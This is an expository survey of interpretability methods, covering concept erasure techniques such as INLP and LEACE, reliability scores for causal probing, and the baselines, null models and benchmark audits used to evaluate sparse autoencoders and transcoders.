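Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, because almost any large change to the activations does some harm. The table covers the setting where BERT can see the word it has to output. Its normal accuracy in that setting is 94%.

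| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

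The probe detected phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always giving the same answer, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT might still use it in earlier layers. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the effect of erasure, though six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

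The result for grammatical relations is much less informative. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys most of what they contain. Removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage.

### Erasing too little

Many studies remove only the direction that a probe found. If the output hardly changes, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If the model uses only the second copy, its output won't change, even though the output depends entirely on y.

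Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The probed property was the answer itself, so any model that solves the task must carry it in its last layer. On this task and one about combining permutations, the models lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction. This small drop would wrongly suggest that the models hardly used the property. After the removal, a new probe was as accurate as the original.

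Jiang then erased the property with INLP. In nine of ten combinations of task and model type, accuracy above chance fell by 78–98%, compared with at most 3.9% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, it fell by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, two pretrained language models that Jiang had fine-tuned, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random removal. In these larger models, INLP often reached its limit of 256 directions before new probes fell to chance, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds.

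Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small models that had to close nested brackets in the right order, and found properties the models did not seem to need. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure, but removing small subspaces that encoded these properties had almost no effect. By contrast, blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points.

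The two studies are compatible because nesting depth is not the answer in the task used by Sharma and colleagues. They also found that the depth and distance directions help compute where the model attends, so a property can contribute to a computation without being necessary for the right answer.

### The smallest change that defeats linear probes

INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which needs no loop. The method relies on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The theorem covers the losses that researchers normally use to train probes, such as cross-entropy.

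If μ is the average of all activations, LEACE replaces each activation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated. P selects the directions in which the averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one makes the smallest average squared change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the concept.

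The guarantee concerns the size of the change to the activations, which is different from the change to the model's behavior or to other properties. Suppose an activation is (z, e), where z is the number of a sentence's subject and e is the number of the noun nearest the verb. Both are +1 for plural and −1 for singular, each is equally common, and they agree 75% of the time. Setting z to zero is not enough, because a probe can still guess it from e. LEACE therefore changes the activation to

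(0, e − 0.5z)

This is the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, but it also changes the information about the other noun. The second value falls from 1 to 0.5 if both nouns are plural, and rises to 1.5 if only the nearest noun is plural. A later component that reads e may respond differently even if it never used z.

A non-linear probe could also still recover the subject's number, z, every time, because the four combinations of z and e give four different values (0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5).

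### How erasure can overstate use

LEACE resembles optimal ablation, but it minimizes the change in the activations rather than in the output. This doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on behavior, so that effect has to be measured.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured it by repeating three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word accuracy, which was 94.1% before erasure.

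| Property | INLP | Random, same size as INLP | LEACE | Random, same size as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Erasing grammatical relations with INLP makes BERT appear to depend on them almost completely, but removing random directions does even more harm. LEACE lowers accuracy by only about 7 points, but the random control accounts for almost none of that drop. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class based on differences between averages, also had a larger effect than its random controls on all three properties.

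The erasure method can also change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. With LEACE, LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions didn't change it. Spectral attribute removal, an earlier method that also stops linear probes from detecting part of speech, raised the loss to 3.24. Using that method alone would have made the effect of part of speech look more than twice as large.

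Even LEACE probably overstates how much some of these models use part of speech. Erasing it raised Pythia-6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57, but a predictor that uses only token frequencies, without context, would have a loss of 2.66. If the model adjusted properly to the missing information, lacking part of speech couldn't hurt it more than lacking the whole context. Some of the harm must therefore come from later layers misinterpreting the altered activations, as in spoofing.

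### A remainder that linear probes can't read

A non-linear remainder causes the opposite error. Suppose z is 0 or 1 and an activation stores it as two numbers. The first is z itself. The second, c, is 0 when z is 0 and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when z is 1. The model outputs |c|, which always equals z.

A linear probe reads z from the first number. LEACE replaces that number with its average, 0.5, and leaves c unchanged because c averages 0 for both values of z. A linear probe can then no longer read z, but the output hasn't changed. A researcher would conclude that the model doesn't use z, although z determines every output.

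*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes how this can happen when researchers repeatedly erase a variable during training. For a standard normal variable x, the connection between x and the output ŷ is

Cov(ŷ, x) = E[ ∇F(h) · ∂h/∂x ]

Here h is the activation, ∂h/∂x is how h changes with x, and ∇F(h) is how the output changes with h. Linear erasure makes the average of ∂h/∂x zero, but the average of the product of ∇F(h) and ∂h/∂x can still be positive. In the example with c, changing z from 0 to 1 moves c up half the time and down half the time, so the average movement is zero, but the output rises in both cases.

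When the erasure was refitted often enough, the model in that study kept using the variable through a code that the linear probe couldn't detect. A model with only a linear output layer above the erasure couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to chance. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether training could get around linear erasure this way. However, training with repeated erasure favored a hidden code, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have one.

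One of Jiang's models, a small Mamba model, was trained without any erasure. After INLP removed 23 directions from it, a new linear probe was right 51.4% of the time on the odd-or-even task, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The answer must have survived in a form that the linear probe missed.

Erasing a concept is harder when non-linear probes must also fail to detect it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that non-linear probes can still detect concepts after earlier methods have been applied. They introduce a method that erases gradually, to track how much useful information is lost as erasure gets stronger. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear probe without destroying other information is infeasible in general, because in the worst case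 an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An erasure can therefore fail by leaving the property in place or by damaging something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues measure both failures with *validation probes*, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention.

*Erasure completeness* measures how close the validation probe's answer is to the intended one. After a perfect erasure, the probe should give all k possible values the same probability. If δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, then

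C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(probe's answer, equal probabilities)

For example, if a probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 and "singular" 0.2, then δ is 0.3 and C is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

*Erasure selectivity* measures how little the probe's answer about another property changes:

S = 1 − δ(answer after, answer before)/m

Here m is the largest distance possible from the original answer, so S is always between 0 and 1. Both scores are averages over many activations. *Reliability* is their harmonic mean:

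R = 2CS/(C + S)

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness and reliability are close to 0 if the property was clearly readable beforehand. An ordinary average of selectivity and completeness would be about 0.5.

The harmonic mean also penalizes interventions that do very little. An intervention with a completeness of 0.20 and a selectivity of 0.98 has a reliability of 0.392/1.18, or 0.33, while one with 0.70 for both has a reliability of 0.70. Their ordinary averages, 0.59 and 0.70, are much closer together.

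### Which interventions scored well

Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, using the task of choosing between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the boy with the keys [opens/open] the door". They changed the subject's number ("boy") and checked whether the nearest noun's number ("keys") stayed readable. Two of the interventions, INLP and RLACE, are erasure methods. The other four are *counterfactual* interventions, which try to switch the number from singular to plural or the reverse. One of these, AlterRep, pushes activations across the boundaries of INLP's linear probes, and the other three follow the gradient of a non-linear probe.

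| Intervention | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

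In the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the erasure methods had the highest selectivity and the lowest completeness. In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear interventions were the most reliable.

More complete interventions generally changed BERT's verb choices more. We should expect this if the scores are sound, because in English the verb's form depends on the subject's number. But the comparison partly reflects the type of intervention. Perfectly switching the number in BERT's representation would make almost every answer wrong, while perfectly erasing it would only reduce BERT to guessing.

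A large effect on behavior also doesn't show that an intervention is precise, because a destructive one can have a large effect too. The gradient methods had their largest effects at settings stronger than their most reliable ones. At those stronger settings, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was lower.

The erasure methods may score low on completeness partly because of the formula. Suppose that after an erasure, the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 on a random half of the sentences and 0.1 on the rest. Its answers contain no information about the subject's number, but C is only 0.2 because the probabilities are far from equal. This could easily happen, because the validation probes are not trained on erased activations. Canby and colleagues also suggest that the scores may be low because erased activations differ from those the probes were trained on, and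 note that no natural sentence has a subject without number.

### When similar probes erase and certify

If researchers use linear probes both to erase a concept and to validate the erasure, the validation will miss any non-linear information about the concept that remains. Training the validation probe on different sentences doesn't fix this, but using a different kind of probe can. Canby and colleagues train their validation probes on different sentences and use non-linear ones for their main results. When they used linear validation probes instead, INLP and RLACE appeared more complete and less selective, but the ranking of the methods by reliability stayed the same.

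Different probes can also rely on the same features that correlate with the property but aren't part of it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma found in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe relied partly on such features even in a setting designed to favor it. An erasure guided by such a probe removes those features too. Canby and colleagues reduced this problem in validation by training probes on sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated.

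Using several different kinds of probe makes a stronger test. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies, then trained three further kinds of non-linear probe from scratch. The probes predicted gender with 54.3–56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They could still predict the person's profession with 73–75% accuracy. On a second dataset, one probe was about 7 points above the baseline. The biography results make a simple leak unlikely, but gender could still be encoded in a way that none of the probes can detect.

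A probe trained after the intervention can also be too strict a test of erasure. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that every linear property stays readable after an edit that only shrinks some directions. If an edit shrinks a signal to a hundredth of its size, a new probe can multiply it by 100. The model's own weights stay fixed, so the model may no longer respond to the signal. A retrained probe tests whether the information remains, while a fixed probe is closer to testing whether the model can still use it in the usual way.

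### Controls that don't rely on a probe

Random removal compares effects on behavior directly, so it doesn't depend on what a probe can detect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it on a language model whose responses sometimes derailed. Removing a fitted direction reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test, and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The random removal also changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each test, so the control had some effect on the model.

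A random direction may still be too easy a comparison, because activations often vary much less along it than along the fitted one. Jiang also removed random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's, and this reduced accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%. The number of directions also matters. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, removing 32 random directions lowered performance on a bracket task by 4%, and removing 100 lowered it by 59%.

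Random removal can't show whether a targeted erasure also removed correlated information. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true value of the erased property as an extra input and trained the later part of the model to use it. If BERT had lost only that property, its accuracy should recover. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran a version of this test on grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 96.6% after erasure with LEACE and 87.1% after erasure with INLP, which suggests INLP had destroyed more than the property. But the true value also helps an intact model, and the added training could repair some unrelated damage. Repeating the test with meaningless labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the training alone.

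## Sparse dictionaries: reconstruction scores and their baselines

Unlike a probe, which can only look for a property that someone has already labeled, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something people can recognize, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. Without labels, they have no right answer to check the dictionary against, so they mostly score how well it reconstructs the activations, which is what they trained it to do.

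### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on the idea of *superposition*, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". If each feature has its own direction, some directions must overlap, but the overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover those features in two steps:

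z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, z, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent* with its own direction, stored as a column of the decoder, W_dec. If only latents 7 and 12 are active, with values 3 and 2, the reconstruction x̂ is three times direction 7 plus twice direction 12, plus the constant b_dec.

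The standard training loss is

loss = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z_j| )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without a limit on activity, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could copy x without explaining it. Some newer designs replace the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK does the same across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

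Two numbers usually summarize the result. *L0* is the average number of active latents, and *explained variance* is

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, and a dictionary that always outputs the average activation has 0.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that good values of both can reveal very little about the learned directions. Suppose every activation lies along a single direction v. If at least two latents may be active, infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and some of them have almost nothing in common. One dictionary could use two directions, one 80 degrees to each side of v, and another could use a similar pair in a perpendicular plane. Adding equal amounts of the two directions in either pair cancels the sideways parts and leaves a multiple of v. But each direction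 in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with each direction in the second, and neither pair includes v itself. The sparsity penalty in the standard loss would favor a single latent along v, because the pairs need much larger latent values, but TopK limits only the number of active latents.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of its effect on the model's output. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one direction that has no effect on later layers, and a variance of 1 along another that determines the answer. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses the information that determines the answer.

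The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that Braun and colleagues found in a real model. At one site, the direction with the highest variance had no function after the first token position. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for it, while one trained on the model's output used two.

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also matter a great deal. *Sparse Feature Circuits* built circuits out of latents and kept the reconstruction errors as extra parts of the circuit. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit depended on errors that nobody had interpreted.

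Adding a dictionary's errors back into the model can also guarantee a perfect score. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with sparse dictionaries and added back whatever the dictionaries missed on each prompt. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, however bad the dictionaries are. The share of influence passing through the errors is more informative, and it was 39% of the influence they traced through the model.

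### Loss recovered and its baseline

To measure the effect on the output, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and see how much the model's loss rises. They usually report this as *loss recovered*. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, defines it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation (zero ablation). As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 100%.

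Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with the dictionary's reconstruction is 3.3. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13.0, loss recovered is 9.7/10, or 97%. If the baseline is instead mean ablation, with a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary recovers 1.7/2, or 85%. A well-chosen constant might lower the baseline loss further, say to 4.0. The last column of the table gives the score of a useless dictionary that outputs the average activation on every input.

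| Baseline | Loss at baseline | Loss recovered, real dictionary | Loss recovered, constant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13.0 | 97% | 80% |
| Mean ablation | 5.0 | 85% | 0% |
| Best constant | 4.0 | 70% | −100% |

The most damaging ablation inflates a dictionary's reconstruction score the most, because it sets the bottom of the scale. With zero ablation as the baseline, the constant average scores 80%, though it carries no information about the input. The effect is reversed in circuit tests, where a gentle ablation inflates the score.

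*SAEBench* uses zero ablation, while Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue for mean ablation in their work on SAEs. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable. Reporting the increase in loss itself would be safer. In the example, an increase of 0.3 means the model's typical probability for the correct token is 26% lower, which sounds much worse than 97% recovered.

According to *SAEBench*, a good balance between sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient. Small gains in that balance don't always make a dictionary better for interpretability.

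### Dictionaries trained on known features

Researchers can check whether reconstruction leads to the right features by making activations out of features chosen in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

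When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. They could explain that much variance without finding the features because, with so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions come close to any given activation. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features.

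In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature, even though rare features may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

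Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active latents, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.897) and the directions closest to the true features (an average similarity of 0.644), while Matryoshka was lowest on both (0.773 and 0.309). All four designs ranked in the same order on the two measures, so explained variance greatly overstated how much the dictionaries had found but still ranked them correctly. On the same benchmark, however, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with a *matching pursuit* encoder, which picks latents one at a time, rebuild activations well but do poorly at finding features, because they exploit the overlap between directions.

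### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used null models, which are deliberately uninformative versions that a good score should rate poorly. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
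- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and direction.

Besides explained variance, they used three common tests. The *interpretability score* measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description. *Sparse probing* measures how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. *Causal editing* copies some latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then give Japan as Paris's country but still give French as its language.

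The best partly random dictionaries scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The separate results make the match look less complete. The table is for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

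| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single null model matched the trained dictionary on both sparse probing and causal editing. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse on probing.

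Across two designs and three model layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence that the two are equally good, because each involved only three training runs.

### How random the baselines were

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of fully aligning with a given feature, but a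 partial match may be enough for an edit to work.

Their own results suggest that the causal editing score depends on how much the directions can learn, though they describe it as largely stable under tighter limits. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. When they froze the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, it was 0.562.

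The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a null model, because it trains the encoder without restriction. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and both sparse probing and the interpretability score depend on this. The frozen encoder is a harder test of those two scores. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so that score is sensitive to some kinds of randomness.

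At the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, causal editing scores were close to 0.5 for both trained and partly random dictionaries. The score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The similar scores at those layers may therefore mean only that none of the dictionaries could edit the model.

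The null models still support the narrower conclusion that an SAE can score well on each of these tests without having learned directions that match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Tests that separate trained from random

There seems to be no direct published reply to the null-model study, but some earlier experiments suggest the opposite. In one, cited by Shi and colleagues, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used the IOI task to test whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as patching in an activation from another sentence. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

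Another experiment used a transformer trained on chess moves, where researchers know the position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well an SAE's latents could reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, and SAEs trained on the same transformer with random weights scored 0.01. Linear probes scored 0.98, so even the best SAEs missed some of the information in the activations. SAEs could also score through a shortcut when the test included pieces on their starting squares. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 with those squares included and 0.01 without them.

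The gap can disappear when there is no known answer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. The retitled conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores in many settings across a wide range of Pythia models. Some of these latents may be genuine, because a random transformer still passes on information about which words are in its input, but they can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

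### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) checked six of the tests in *SAEBench* in three ways. Two of these tests are less familiar. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether this degrades that probe more than the others. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents linked to gender.

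Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The last column shows how far apart two single-run results must be before the difference is reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
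| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Trained and partly random dictionaries differ by 0.03 on sparse probing, which is less than the 0.035 difference that this version of the test can reliably detect in single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which helps, but the test is still too coarse to be strong evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

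Chanin also tracked scores as SAEs trained, assuming that a sound score should generally rise during training. TPP and SCR both fell during training when measured by ablating 500 latents, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

The remaining check used SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 known features and 35 SAEs of 4,096 latents each. TPP's rank correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features was −0.03 at 10 latents. SCR's was 0.65 at 10 latents but −0.64 at 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE that contained 4,096 of the true features and always gave their exact values. SCR at its standard setting ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

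Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR and finds the version of sparse probing with 113 datasets the most reliable, because it gives repeatable results and separates different designs well. But the audit could test only an artificial analogue of sparse probing against known features. That analogue tracked the quality of the directions fairly well until its scores neared their maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

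Comparing similar SAEs is harder still. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures found differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those were reconstruction measures. No other score separated the SAEs as clearly as squared error. This is unsurprising, since the SAEs were trained to reduce squared error, and it may help explain why researchers keep relying on it.

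### Is targeted probe perturbation circular?

TPP selects latents by the damage they do to a probe and then measures that damage. This looks like double dipping, but the score also subtracts the average damage to the other probes, which the selection ignores. Suppose an SAE has two latents that affect the probe for "nurse":

| Latent | Damage to "nurse" probe | Damage to other probes | Difference |
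|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If TPP ablates one latent, it selects B and gives a score of 0.05, even though A isolates the concept much better. The selection guarantees damage to the intended probe, but not a high score. It therefore only partly fits TPP to its own score, and can even lower that score.

The larger problem is that the same probe selects the latents and judges the result. If the probe relies on a feature that merely correlates with being a nurse, TPP will reward latents for that feature instead. As with concept erasure, it would help to judge the result with a separate probe, trained on texts without the correlation. TPP also doesn't measure the model's own behavior.

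Circularity also can't explain everything wrong with TPP. A score that only rewarded its own selection would tend to be too high, but TPP falls with training. On SynthSAEBench, TPP tracked SAE quality better when the target features were ones the SAE was too small to include. Chanin suggests that it measures some kind of mixing between features. Shi and colleagues report that TPP was higher for SAEs trained on a random transformer than for SAEs trained on a real one, although the random model's probes also started from a much lower accuracy.

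### Transcoders that fit their own test

A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the outputs of several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares both with adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead.

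In the main comparison, the Goodfire team replaced all four MLPs in their small language model and measured the increase in loss. Parameter decomposition did better than the transcoders at every level of sparsity. But the team had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's output, which is close to what the test measures. They had trained the transcoders to reproduce activations layer by layer, and they acknowledge that the comparison was arguably unfair.

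In an appendix, they retrained the transcoders to preserve the output too. This required choosing whether each transcoder receives the input its MLP would receive in the original model or an altered input that includes errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for parameter decomposition. The two single figures are the best results.

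| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The choice mattered because the transcoders had learned to correct one another's errors, rather than each learning what its own MLP does. Suppose the first transcoder's output is always 1 too low and the second learns to add an extra 1. The total is right although both transcoders are wrong, and the error appears only when someone tests them under other conditions. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

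With matched training, parameter decomposition no longer had the best score. Transcoders trained and tested on original inputs reached 0.23 with 16 active latents per layer, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition (lower is better). The team regards the decomposition's worse score as an expected trade-off for faithfulness. The decomposition's stability is evidence in its favor, since it uses the model's own weights, but that stability also comes partly from training with random and adversarial masks, which had already exposed it to conditions like those in both tests.

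Training on the output also made the transcoders less consistent between training runs. The team trained each kind twice with different random seeds and matched every latent to its nearest counterpart in the other run. The average similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on activations and 0.44 for those trained on the output. The team is unsure how much this matters, because a network may have more than one good decomposition.

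### Matching latents to human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) trained SAEs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the latents with labels that people had given to photographs. The labels covered details of birds, such as "striped belly", and objects in everyday scenes.

They matched each label to as many as three latents. A match is good if at least one of the latents is active on most images with the label and none is active on most images without it. But a latent could match "striped belly" by responding to the kind of background where striped birds usually appear. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, and measured

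TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the change in how often the latents matched to the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same change for the latents matched to the removed attribute. If adding stripes raises the first rate by 0.4 and removing the plain belly lowers the second by 0.3, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. Latents that never respond get 0, so the score doesn't reward an SAE for having them.

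Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower for both controls, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing scores failed this check on at least one set of images. One of them, CKNNA, measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE. The untrained SAE scored higher on it than the trained ones, possibly because random weights can preserve distances quite well without separating any concepts. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that two of the existing scores were designed to judge single latents, not whole SAEs.

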